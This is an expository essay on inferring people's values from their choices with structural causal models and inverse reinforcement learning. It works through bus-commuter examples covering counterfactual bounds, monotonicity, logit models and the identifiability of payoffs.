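# Inferring human values from choices with causal models: the assumptions required

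## Choices as part of a causal model

Inferring values from choices means working back from what people do to what matters to them. A commuter who pays for the bus instead of driving gives some evidence that the trip is worth the fare to her. Economists use such evidence to estimate demand and to judge who loses from a tax. Computer scientists use it to infer a person's goals from recorded behaviour, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. But the evidence is indirect, because the commuter may have taken the bus after misreading the timetable or because a neighbour had blocked her car in.

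Analysts can infer a person's values from a choice more exactly by writing down the causes of the choice and asking what she would have done if one of them had been different. For example, they might ask whether she would have paid double, or whether she would have driven if she had known that parking was free. Any answer depends on a model of the causes and on assumptions about its unobserved parts. Much of the disagreement in the field is about how strong those assumptions may be.

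### The choice as an equation

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. The noise terms stand for background conditions that the model leaves unexplained. Their values determine all the other variables, so the only uncertainty in the model is about the noise. In *Structural counterfactuals* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl credits this form of model to econometricians of the 1940s and 1950s. Pearl used it to develop the theory of counterfactuals that most later work either uses or disputes.

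Suppose a town's commuters either take the bus or drive, and the bus company runs a trial in which a coin toss sets each commuter's fare at 2 or 4. At a fare of 2, 60% take the bus, compared with 30% at a fare of 4. A model of this trial needs equations for the fare (set by the coin toss), each commuter's beliefs about the journey, and the choice. In the choice equation, each commuter takes the option with the highest sum of utility and a noise term, given the options, the prices and their beliefs. Utility is a number for how much an option is worth to the commuter. The noise term covers whatever makes people in the same observed situation choose differently, such as rain at one end of town, a sore knee or a heavy bag.

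Suppose driving has a utility of 0 and the bus has a utility of 0.9 − 0.15 × fare, with beliefs held fixed. Only the difference between the two noise terms affects the choice, so a single variable, U, can represent the unobserved factors that favor the car on a given morning. The commuter takes the bus when U is at most 0.9 − 0.15 × fare. If U is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the cut-off is 0.6 at a fare of 2, so 60% ride, and 0.3 at a fare of 4, so 30% ride. This uniform distribution keeps the arithmetic short, but applied work more often uses logit choice, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility. The coin toss matters more than the shape of the noise distribution because it guarantees that no confounder (a variable that affects both the situation a person faces and what they choose in it) explains the fall from 60% to 30%.

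### Pearl's three steps

Dana drew the fare of 2 and took the bus. Pearl computes whether she would have taken it at a fare of 4 in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means inferring the noise from what happened. Before Dana chose, her U could have been anything from 0 to 1. She rode at a fare of 2, so it was at most 0.6, and every value from 0 to 0.6 remains equally likely. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a driver picks one of two routes at random and hits a traffic jam. The jam makes it more likely that something was slowing traffic on both routes that day, so the other route is also more likely to have been slow.

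In the action step, the analyst replaces the equation for the fare with "fare = 4" and leaves the rest of the model alone. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why this step needs care, using the example of a commuter who took the bus, arrived late and wonders what would have happened if they had cycled. To answer that, someone has to decide what stays constant, such as the weather, and what may change. Pearl's rule is to keep the noise terms as they were, along with every equation except the replaced one. So Dana's knee and the rain stay the same, and the analyst changes only her fare.

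To predict, we then recompute Dana's choice at a fare of 4. She rides if U is at most 0.3, which holds for half of the range from 0 to 0.6, so the probability that she would still have ridden is 50%.

Abduction can reveal more when the outcome is a measured quantity with additive noise. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) explains that the gap between the observed and predicted values then identifies the noise, which the analyst can reuse under another action. If the equation predicts 11 bus trips a month at Dana's fare and she makes 14, her noise is 3, and she would make 3 more trips than predicted at any other fare. A single yes-or-no choice only places the noise in a range, which is one reason discrete choices are weak evidence about the person who made them.

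### Predicting ridership, explaining Dana, and knowing what she values

Three questions about this trial are easy to confuse. The first is the bus company's, which wants to know how many people will ride if it charges everyone 4. This is a policy prediction, a prediction of how choices in a population would be distributed after a stated change. The second is an individual counterfactual, which asks whether Dana in particular would have ridden at 4, given that she did ride at 2. The third is about Dana's values, such as what the bus is worth to her or whether a fare of 4 would leave her worse off.

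Disciplines use the word "counterfactual" differently. Economists usually mean a policy prediction. In a transport study, for example, a "counterfactual fare" is a fare that the company has not yet charged, and the result is a forecast of ridership. Philosophers and many computer scientists reserve the word for questions like the one about Dana. Pearl uses it for both, but distinguishes prospective counterfactuals, about the average effect of a contemplated action, from retrospective ones, about a case whose outcome is already known. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) sets out the ladder in mathematical form. The company's question belongs to the level of "doing" and Dana's to the level of "imagining".

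Experiments can show whether a policy prediction is right. The trial measured the 30% at a fare of 4. The invented equation predicts 45% at a fare of 3. Nobody has charged that fare yet, but the company can test the prediction by charging it to a random group next month.

Experiments do not, in general, settle individual counterfactuals. Dana faced a fare of 2 that morning, so we did not observe what she would have chosen at a fare of 4. Pearl similarly notes that no trial can measure what fraction of the patients who recovered under a treatment would have failed to recover without it, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. But he also notes that in linear systems, experiments are enough to estimate the average outcome of a retrospective question. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual realizable if some physical operations could produce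 samples from the distribution it refers to, including the dependence between several outcomes for the same unit. Some well-defined counterfactuals are not realizable.

A guessing game shows how much the two kinds of question can differ. In the version in *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019), a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the flip of a fair coin and loses a dollar for guessing wrong. Over many rounds, guessing heads and guessing tails each win about half the time, so the guess has no effect on the expected result. But a player who has just won can be certain that the other guess would have lost. This follows from the rule that a guess wins only if it matches the coin, which can't be inferred from the win rates alone.

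Choices may have an advantage over medical outcomes because the company can offer Dana a fare of 4 tomorrow, but such repeated trials help only with a further assumption. Tomorrow it may not rain, and today's trip may have given Dana a taste for the bus. Suppose that 40% of those who rode at a fare of 2 on Monday ride at a fare of 4 on Tuesday. To treat this as the share who would have ridden at 4 on Monday, the analyst must assume that the noise takes the same values on Tuesday as on Monday, which Monday's choices cannot confirm.

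### Response types

The 50% for Dana came from an equation with invented numbers. To see how much of that figure the trial results alone would support, we can set aside utility and noise and sort the commuters by response type. A person's response type is their full list of choices, one for each situation they might have faced. With two fares and a yes-or-no choice, there are four types: a commuter may ride at both fares, only at 2, only at 4, or at neither.

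The trial shows that 60% of commuters would ride at a fare of 2 and 30% would ride at a fare of 4. Both figures include those who would ride at both fares. If *a* is the share who would ride at both, then 0.6 − *a* would ride only at 2, 0.3 − *a* only at 4, and the remaining 0.1 + *a* at neither fare. No share can be negative, so *a* can be anything from 0 to 0.3. Of the 60% who would ride at a fare of 2, the fraction who would still ride at 4 is *a* divided by 0.6, which can be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

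| Response type | Smallest overlap | Independent draws at each fare | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides at both fares | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| Rides only at 2 | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Rides only at 4 | 30% | 12% | 0% |
| Never rides | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| **Of those who ride at 2, share who would still ride at 4** | **0%** | **30%** | **50%** |

Each column of shares reproduces the trial's results exactly, with 60% on the bus at a fare of 2 and 30% at a fare of 4. A larger trial would not help to choose between the columns, since it would only measure these two percentages more precisely. The trial does not identify the answer, meaning that it cannot fix the answer uniquely however much data there is. It gives only bounds, the range of answers that remain possible.

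*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives such bounds in general. It treats the shares of the types as unknowns and the data as linear constraints on them, then uses linear programming to find the largest and smallest possible values of the quantity of interest. The bounds are sharp, meaning that no one can narrow them without stronger assumptions. For the bus, the formula puts the probability that a rider at 2 would have stayed off at 4 between 50% and 100%, which restates the range in the table. The same method shows that between 43% and 86% of the commuters who drew a fare of 4 and drove would have ridden at 2. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) gives the underlying rule that Pearl's three steps yield a number when the analyst knows the form of the equations, and only bounds otherwise.

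### What monotonicity adds

If we assume that a higher fare never attracts a rider, a kind of condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, then the share who ride only at 4 is zero, so 0.3 − *a* = 0 and *a* = 0.3. The 30% who ride at 4 would all have ridden at 2 as well, so exactly half of the 60% who ride at 2 would still ride at 4. Among commuters who drove at a fare of 4, the share who would have ridden at 2 also narrows from a range to a single figure, 43%.

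The assumption is a small one about rationality. Suppose that on a given morning the bus trip is worth a fixed amount of money to each commuter, who rides when the fare does not exceed that amount. Anyone who would pay 4 would then also pay 2, and no fixed amount could describe a commuter who rides only at 4. The assumption doesn't require a straight-line utility or a flat distribution of noise, and the answer of 50% did not depend on those parts of the invented equation. The assumption also makes response types some evidence of what the trip is worth. It is worth at least 4 to the 30% who ride at both fares, between 2 and 4 to the 30% who ride only at 2, and less than 2 to everyone else.

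Even small assumptions can be false. For example, a commuter who hates crowds might board because a fare of 4 suggests that the bus will be half empty. If 30% of the town were like this, and nobody rode at both fares, the left-hand column would be correct.

Monotonicity also requires an assumption about noise, that the trip is worth the same to Dana that morning at either fare. In the middle column her noise is drawn again for each fare, so by chance 12% of commuters ride only at 4, although all of them would rather pay less. Park, Yang and Icard (2026) point out in *Counterfactual spaces* that the standard structural model defines the actual and imagined worlds as sharing all their noise. In their framework, the two worlds may share all of it, none of it, or any amount in between. If each commuter has some chance of keeping the same U at the other fare and otherwise draws a new one, the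 share who would still ride at 4 rises from 30% to 50% as that chance rises from zero to one.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) describes an ongoing dispute over whether response types exist at all. Pearl assumes that every probability reflects some unobserved fact about the unit which, together with the observed causes, determines the outcome. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that this assumes determinism without justification, and that the counterfactual has no meaning where no such fact exists. Beckers keeps counterfactuals without assuming determinism. He argues that if a model already lists all the real causes of a choice, nothing else links the outcomes at the two fares, so they are independent. On the bus figures that would give exactly 30%. But a model containing only the fare is far from complete. Dana lives the same distance from the stop whatever she pays,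 and a shared cause of that kind pushes the answer above 30%. For commuters, then, the independence rule gives a usable answer only once the model includes the distances, the knees and the weather.

The company's trial could disprove monotonicity but not prove it. If ridership had risen with the fare, the assumption would have been false. Tian and Pearl give a stricter test for analysts who also have records of people outside the experiment, but data that pass it are still compatible with models in which some people respond in the opposite direction. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) separates trials that analysts can run from assumptions they have to make. In its medical example, no trial can measure the probability that physical activity causes a person's diabetes, but an analyst may assume monotonicity by setting that probability to zero on substantive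 grounds. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes separating the testable part of a model from the part the analyst chooses. For the bus, the 60% and the 30% would be testable, and the overlap between them would be a choice that the analyst states openly.

With more than two options, even monotonicity is not enough. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) constructs two models of a patient who can end up in any of four states. Both models give the same probabilities for every experiment, but for a patient who reached state 2 under one treatment, the first predicts state 3 under the other treatment and the second predicts state 4. The same problem arises for the commuter if she owns a bicycle. A higher fare drives some riders off the bus, and we cannot tell from ridership figures alone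 which of them would have cycled.

### From choice to welfare

Even a complete list of response types would not settle what Dana values, because her choice, preference, values and welfare can differ, though ordinary speech treats them as one. Her *choice* is what she did, in this case boarding the bus. Her *preference* is a ranking of options, including many she never faced. A choice can fail to match it, as when she takes the bus out of habit on a day she would rather drive. Her *values* are what the ranking is based on, perhaps a quiet half hour or cleaner air, and two commuters with the same ranking may hold quite different values. Her *welfare* is how well off she is by her own values. If the bus breaks down, she may be worse off than if she had driven, even though she chose and preferred the bus and her values have not changed.

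In most formal work, utility is a set of numbers that represents a preference. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows how much an analyst can recover from preferences alone. In its setup, a person ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if it rains, lower the fare; otherwise leave it". If the ranking obeys certain axioms, there exist a causal model, a probability for the background conditions and a utility for outcomes such that the person prefers one intervention to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Indifference between interventions can reveal beliefs about causes. If Dana dislikes crowds but is indifferent between "set the fare to 4" and "set the fare to 4 and clear the aisles", she must believe that a fare of 4 already clears the aisles.

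This is a strong result, and it would separate a false belief about crowding from Dana's utility, where a cruder analysis might put it. But it assumes a full ranking of every intervention, whereas a commuter makes only one yes-or-no choice a day. It also takes that ranking as given, so if a habit or a craving shapes how Dana ranks things, it becomes part of her utility, and the axioms don't identify it as a mistake. Treating that utility as a measure of her welfare requires the further assumption that her ranking follows her values.

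The bus example has used three kinds of assumptions. Assumptions about rationality connect what people choose with what they prefer, such as the assumption that a higher fare never causes anyone to board. Assumptions about noise concern what the unobserved part of the choice is, how it is distributed, and whether it stays the same when the fare changes. Assumptions about causal structure concern which variables produce the choice, what people believe about those variables, and whether something else affects both the fare and the choice.

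Five views differ on how much an analyst may assume about the way values cause choices. On the structural view, people choose rationally apart from noise of a known form, so an analyst can compute their utilities from their choices. Proponents of the bounds view assume only that preferences are consistent, and accept a range of answers where the data fit more than one. Behavioural economists include mistakes in the model, treating inattention or inertia as a separate cause of choice. Sceptics reply that an analyst cannot use choices to separate values from mistakes, because many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. On the constructed-preference view, people often form a preference while choosing, so there may have been no fixed preference to infer.

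## The structural view: assume rational choice with noise of a known form

Proponents of the structural view compute utilities from choices by writing down a complete model of the chooser, including her beliefs, her patience and the distribution of the noise in her choices. The economist Daniel McFadden worked out the method for single choices in the 1970s, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to choices that affect later ones. Most inverse reinforcement learning relies on much the same assumptions.

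The case for such strong assumptions is that they let researchers answer questions that weaker ones leave open. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone can't show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then solved the model again for other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher fuel tax, would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of past purchases would not have supported the forecast or the claim about who gains.

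### From choice frequencies to utilities

McFadden's model gives each option its own noise term and assumes that the terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a single-peaked curve with a longer tail on the right. As Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) explain in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Gumbel noise leads to logit choice, while Gaussian noise leads to a different rule called probit. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic curve, so for the commuters in the fare trial

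probability of bus = exp(bus) / [exp(bus) + exp(car)],

where "bus" and "car" on the right stand for the two utilities. If we divide this by the matching formula for the car, the denominators cancel and leave exp(bus − car). Taking logarithms gives

bus − car = ln(probability of bus / probability of car).

At a fare of 4, 70% of the town drove and 30% took the bus, so the utility of driving was higher by ln(7/3), about 0.85. At a fare of 2, 60% took the bus and 40% drove, so the utility of the bus was higher by ln(1.5), about 0.41. Raising the fare by 2 therefore lowered the utility of the bus by 1.25, or 0.63 per unit of money. A commuter whose two noise terms were equal would be indifferent at a fare of about 2.65.

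The model can also be used to estimate the loss from the higher fare. With the noise centred on zero, the average utility of a commuter's best option is ln[exp(bus) + exp(car)], which falls from 0.92 to 0.36. Dividing this drop by 0.63 gives a loss of about 0.89 in money per commuter, which is a loss of welfare only if utility measures welfare. The figure is an average over the whole town, including people who would have driven anyway and lost nothing.

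These utilities have no natural zero, since adding 10 to the utility of both options would not change the predicted choices. They are measured in units of the spread of the noise. If commuters in another town respond half as strongly to the fare, they may care less about money, or their choices may be noisier because their mornings are less predictable.

The shape of the noise matters most outside the range of the data. At a fare of 3, the uniform noise used earlier predicts that 45% of the town will ride and logit predicts 44%, so a trial at that fare could hardly distinguish them. At a fare of 6, uniform noise predicts that nobody will ride and logit predicts that 11% will, and the original trial gives no reason to prefer either figure.

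### The red bus and the blue bus

A well-known objection to logit is that it mispredicts choices when a duplicate option is added. Suppose half of a town drives and the other half takes a red bus, so that the two options have equal utility. The bus company then adds a blue bus that runs at the same times and differs only in colour. No driver has a reason to switch, so half the town should still drive and the two buses should split the other half. But logit gives each of the three options a third of the town because their utilities are equal, so it predicts that a sixth of the town will switch from driving to taking the bus.

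The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent across options. The model draws a new noise term for the blue bus, so a sore knee that puts a commuter off the red bus has no effect on how she rates the blue one, even though both have the same steps. In general, the ratio of any two logit probabilities depends only on the utilities of those two options, so a new option takes riders from all the others in proportion to their shares, however closely it resembles one of them.

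Structural modellers have replied by dropping the assumption that the noise terms are independent. Multinomial probit, which Benavoli and Azzimonti describe alongside logit, allows them to be correlated. If the red and blue buses share the same noise, the car keeps its half share. Nested logit, a related model, groups similar options and adds a parameter, λ, that measures how independent the noise is within the group. In this example the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ), which is one third when λ is 1, 41% when λ is 0.5, and close to a half when λ is close to zero.

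Another reply is to let tastes vary between people. Suppose half the town prefers the bus by 3 units and the other half prefers the car by 3. The town still splits evenly before the blue bus arrives, and each person still follows logit, but the blue bus mostly attracts riders from the red one, so the car's share falls only to 47%.

So the objection rules out independent noise among people with identical tastes, but not the wider approach. The repairs do require more information, however. Records from before the blue bus arrived fit every value of λ equally well, because they contain only one kind of bus. To estimate λ, an analyst needs choices from menus with and without close substitutes, or must judge for herself which options people regard as alike.

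### Choices that affect later choices

Buying a car today changes tomorrow's options much more than catching a bus does. Suppose a commuter travels either by car or by bus each month. If she chooses the car and has none, she buys one first, and if she chooses the bus and has a car, she sells it. The two states are starting the month with a car and starting it without one. Long records show that she travels by car in 20% of the months she starts without one and in 90% of the months she starts with one.

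Rust's model assumes that she looks ahead. Write r(a, x) for the payoff of action *a* in state *x*, the name that dynamic econometrics gives to utility. The discount factor β is the weight she puts on next month relative to this one. Three equations then describe her:

- v(a, x) = r(a, x) + β × the expected V of next month's state
- V(x) = ln of the sum, over all actions, of exp(v(a, x))
- p(a, x) = exp(v(a, x)) / exp(V(x))

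Here v is the worth of an action, including its consequences, V is the worth of being in a state, and p is the probability of choosing the action, given by the logit formula with v in place of utility. Rust's procedure estimates the payoffs by starting from a guess, solving the first two equations for V, comparing the predicted probabilities with the records, and repeating with a better guess.

The logit inversion still works, but it now returns differences in v. When she starts the month with a car, the log-odds of travelling by car are ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20. That figure combines what a month of driving is worth to her with the advantage of still owning a car next month.

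### The same equations in inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, reaches these equations from a different starting point. The analyst describes behaviour by its features, such as minutes on the road or hills climbed, and totals how much of each a person accumulates. Many decision rules would produce the same totals. The analyst chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random rule that matches the totals, to avoid assuming any pattern that the data do not require. The solution gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum of the features is the reward function.

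A single choice shows why the result is logit. The probabilities p(a) must sum to one and maximize average reward plus entropy, Σ p(a)r(a) − Σ p(a) ln p(a). At the maximum, r(a) − ln p(a) is the same for every action, so ln p(a) equals r(a) minus a constant, which is the logit rule. The maximum value is ln Σ exp(r(a)), the same expression as the average utility of the best option in the fare trial. For choices over time, replacing r with v in the same steps gives the three equations above.

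Rawat and Rust show that the match extends to estimation. An economist who adjusts the feature weights to make the observed choices as likely as possible stops exactly when the model's feature totals equal the observed ones, which is the condition that Ziebart started from. The fields interpret the randomness differently, since economists attribute it to circumstances that the chooser sees but the analyst doesn't. The match also doesn't cover every method, because an earlier Bayesian version by Ramachandran and Amir (2007) uses logit choice but computes future value as if later choices had no noise, so its equations differ.

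Computer scientists have applied these methods at a scale that economists rarely attempt. Ziebart's group correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a set of Pittsburgh taxi trips that were not used to fit the model. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. These results are good evidence that the equations can predict behaviour, but they don't show that the recovered rewards are the travellers' own, because different rewards can predict the same routes.

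### What the analyst must already know

To use the equations, an analyst has to know the discount factor, the distribution of the noise, and how actions change the state.

The same choices can imply very different payoffs depending on the discount factor, β. If a month on the bus has a payoff of zero, and selling the car brings nothing, the commuter's records imply that a month of driving a car she already owns is worth 2.20 when β is 0, but only 0.33 when β is 0.9. A patient commuter also keeps the car to avoid paying for a new one later, so less enjoyment of driving is enough to explain the 90%. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) reports that most studies set the discount factor somewhere between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values.

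The usual model assumes that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution and is drawn independently each month. A commuter with a lasting, unrecorded fondness for cars would violate independence. Her long runs of driving would look like evidence of a high switching cost, although she would drive just as much if switching were free. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, treat separating real dynamics from this kind of persistence as a central problem, and warn that assuming the wrong noise distribution also distorts the estimated model's predictions.

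The analyst can partly observe how states change, for example by counting how often cars break down, but the commuter's choice depends on what she expects. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that her beliefs match the true frequencies. When the payoffs are beyond dispute, the analyst can instead infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), which assumed that winning was the server's only goal and inferred what each server believed about where to aim.

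### Why the payoffs stay open

Even when all three are known, the choices do not determine the payoffs. With A actions and X states, there are AX unknown payoffs. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so only A − 1 of them are independent, or (A − 1)X over all the states, which leaves X payoffs free. The commuter has two actions and two states, hence four payoffs, but her records provide only two numbers, 20% and 90%. Rust published the basic result in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar developed it in 2002.

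Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a compact derivation. The third equation of the model says that V(x) = v(a, x) − ln p(a, x). Replacing v with its definition and rearranging gives

r(a, x) = V(x) − β × expected V of the next state + ln p(a, x).

The records give p and the movement between states, and the analyst has assumed β, so only V is missing. We can choose any X numbers for V, one per state, and the formula returns payoffs that reproduce the observed choices exactly.

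Now suppose the analyst knows the payoffs of one action, J, in every state. For that action the formula becomes X linear equations in the X unknown values of V. They have exactly one solution because β is below 1. Stacking the states into vectors, and writing F for the matrix of transition probabilities under an action and I for the identity matrix, the solution is

V = (I − βF_J)⁻¹ (r_J − ln p_J).

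Putting this V back into the formula for any other action gives

r_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹ (r_J − ln p_J) + ln p_a.

The payoffs of one action therefore determine the payoffs of all the others. When β is zero, the matrices drop out, leaving r_a − r_J = ln p_a − ln p_J, the inversion for single choices.

For the commuter, let β be 0.9 and set both bus payoffs to zero, which means that selling the car brings her nothing. If she travels by bus, she always starts the next month without a car, so V without a car satisfies V = 0.9V − ln 0.8, which gives 2.23. V with a car is 0.9 × 2.23 − ln 0.1 = 4.31. The payoff of buying a car and driving it is then 2.23 − 0.9 × 4.31 + ln 0.2 = −3.26, and the payoff of driving a car she already owns is 4.31 − 0.9 × 4.31 + ln 0.9 = 0.33. The table compares these payoffs with two other sets.

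| | Selling the car brings 0 | Selling the car brings 3 | Payoff is the log of the choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, no car to sell | 0 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Bus, after selling the car | 0 | 3 | −2.30 |
| Car, after buying one | −3.26 | −5.96 | −1.61 |
| Car, already owned | 0.33 | 0.63 | −0.11 |
| **Travels by car if she starts without one** | **20%** | **20%** | **20%** |
| **Travels by car if she starts with one** | **90%** | **90%** | **90%** |

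If the car sells for 3 more, owning it is worth more, so her behaviour stays the same only if buying it costs her 2.7 more and each month of driving is worth 0.3 more. We therefore can't determine from her choices whether she values a month of driving at 0.33 or 0.63. Adding the same constant to every option doesn't affect a single choice, but when she makes choices over time, a bonus attached to one state also makes moving there more attractive, so the other payoffs have to change to compensate.

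The right-hand column shows an extreme case, in which every payoff equals the logarithm of the action's observed probability, so V is zero in both states and the commuter has no reason to plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts its method from this solution, which exists for any behaviour as long as the person sometimes takes every action. Choices made under one set of conditions therefore cannot test the model's assumptions about how she chooses, unless the payoffs are restricted. The model fits perfectly even if she never maximized anything, and then the recovered reward need not be hers.

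### Setting the payoff of one action

The usual remedy is to pick an action, such as doing nothing, and set its payoff to zero in every state, as Rust did in his model of engine replacement. In some applications this assumption is easy to defend. In a study of serialized fiction that Rawat and Rust summarize, Lee and colleagues (2026) set the payoff of stopping to zero for readers, who can stop at any episode. But Rawat and Rust call the general assumption "far from innocuous", because if the value is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the data perfectly.

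Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how the error spreads in a simulated firm that decides when to enter and leave a market. The analyst cannot separate the entry cost, the running costs and the scrap value on exit, so analysts commonly set one of them to zero. If running costs are set to zero, the firm looks more profitable than it is, and the model needs inflated estimates of both the entry cost and the scrap value to fit how often the firm enters. If scrap value is set to zero, the estimated entry cost is too low and can even be negative.

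They also checked such a restriction against outside data. Scott's (2013) model of American farmland had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the resale price of farmland to measure V, the one quantity that choices don't determine, and rejected the hypothesis that those costs were zero. Only some of the model's predictions depended on that mistake. The check requires the further assumption that land prices reflect what the land is worth to the farmers who own it.

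Often nobody knows the payoff of any single action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that it is enough to fix a weighted average of the payoffs in each state, with weights the analyst chooses. The procedure estimates the choice probabilities, then solves one linear equation and returns a unique reward. In medicine, for example, separate records of patients' outcomes might supply the average for each condition. Using a measurement instead of an arbitrary zero seems an improvement, but it works only if the recorded outcome is what the decision-maker was trying to achieve.

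### Restricting the form of the payoffs

An analyst can also reduce the number of unknowns. If the payoff of a trip is a fixed amount per minute plus a fixed amount per unit of cost, there are only two numbers to estimate, however many states there are. Such a restriction may be testable. For example, some inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that rewards depend only on the state, not on the action. If that were true of the commuter, she would choose between bus and car only by where each leads. Since each option leads to the same place whether or not she starts with a car, she would travel by car equally often in both states. She does so 20% of the time in one state and 90% in the other, so the assumption doesn't hold for her.

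Economic theory rarely implies that payoffs follow a linear formula, but it often suggests their shape, for instance that a payoff rises with profitability or that each additional gain adds less. Hao and colleagues show that enough shape restrictions of the right kind can identify both the discount factor and the payoffs, without setting any action's payoff to zero. By their count, a model with J states needs at least J + 1 further restrictions when the discount factor is also unknown, so the commuter example, with two states, needs at least three.

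They applied the idea to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. In one group of fields, farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. For this group, assuming only that payoffs do not fall when market profitability rises puts the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. Even the top of that range is below the values assumed in most studies. The method gives only a range, but it rests on an assumption few people would dispute, whereas a discount factor of 0.95 is usually just a convention.

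### Observing the same person under different conditions

Observing choices under different conditions can help identify a person's reward function, even though observing more choices of the same kind does not. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proposed letting the learner choose the environments in which it watches a person act. They showed that a few well-chosen experiments recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, which no amount of watching in one fixed environment can do.

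Two environments are often enough to identify the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved this for the case where the same reward governs behaviour under two sufficiently different transition rules, or two discount factors. It works because, in the formula for r, each environment has its own unknown V, which makes 2X unknowns, but both must give the same payoffs, which supplies AX equations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) worked out exactly when two or three environments suffice.

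Suppose a fault is discovered in the commuter's model of car, and from now on each car has a one-in-five chance of failing by the end of the month, leaving its owner with nothing to drive or sell. The three sets of payoffs in the table now give different predictions. If selling brings 0, she will travel by car in 81% of the months she starts with one. If selling brings 3, the figure drops to 60%, because she has more to gain by selling before the car fails. With the log-probability payoffs, it stays at 90%. A long enough record under the new conditions would show which set to keep. The two records together contain four probabilities, and apart from the constant there are only three payoffs to find, so one probability is left to test the model.

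All of this requires the payoffs to stay the same while the conditions change. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, state this requirement and note that without it each environment is a separate problem. The requirement could easily fail for the commuter, who may enjoy driving less once she knows the car is unreliable. Cao and Rolland's theorems are also about two agents or experts with the same reward. If the second environment involves a second person, the analyst has to assume that the two people share the same values, which in many applications is close to what she wanted to find out.

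Where experiments are possible, choosing them well can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner requests demonstrations in whichever environment should reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least. In sets of 100 mazes, the version that did this from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes with no solution, where the demonstrator's aimless wandering showed that no reachable square was worth more than another.

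Their other experiments suggest that having several environments can matter more than actively choosing between them. After 100 demonstrations in one collection of evenly varied environments, the worst-case loss in new environments was 18.2 for a learner that used only one environment, 3.2 for one that cycled through them all, and 2.9 for the active learner. But the demonstrator was a computer program that followed the logit rule with a known amount of noise, and its reward never changed. The experiments show how efficiently the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't test whether people satisfy those assumptions.

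Conditions can also differ too little to be useful. Liu and Lin study choosers whose payoffs depend on what others do, such as bus riders who value a ride less when the bus is full. The analyst sees only an average over the other people's behaviour, and needs that behaviour to vary as well as the transition rule. In their smallest example, with two states and two actions on each side, two transition rules and three patterns of rival behaviour are enough to fix the payoffs up to a constant. Rivals who act with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 meet this condition, but the analyst learns almost nothing from such small differences. Even in the most favourable case, a tenth of the variation requires about a hundred times as much data.

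Liu and Lin's evidence from US airlines shows how severe the problem can be. On 241 routes where both American Airlines and Southwest operate, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the quarters studied, so there is little evidence of how American would value a route without Southwest. Even for the best-measured effect of a rival's presence, the range of plausible values was 52.7 units wide on the logit scale, compared with 8.9 for the whole spread of observed behaviour. Narrowing that range to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

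## The bounds view: assume only consistent preferences

Proponents of the bounds view make only the assumptions about people that they are willing to defend, and they report the full range of answers that fit the data. Charles Manski's *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities* (2007) shows how to do this for choices from menus that nobody has yet offered. One version of his method assumes only that people have strict preferences, meaning that each person ranks the options without ties. If the analyst also knows the form of the noise, as in logit choice, the prediction is usually a single number (Molinari, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, 2020).

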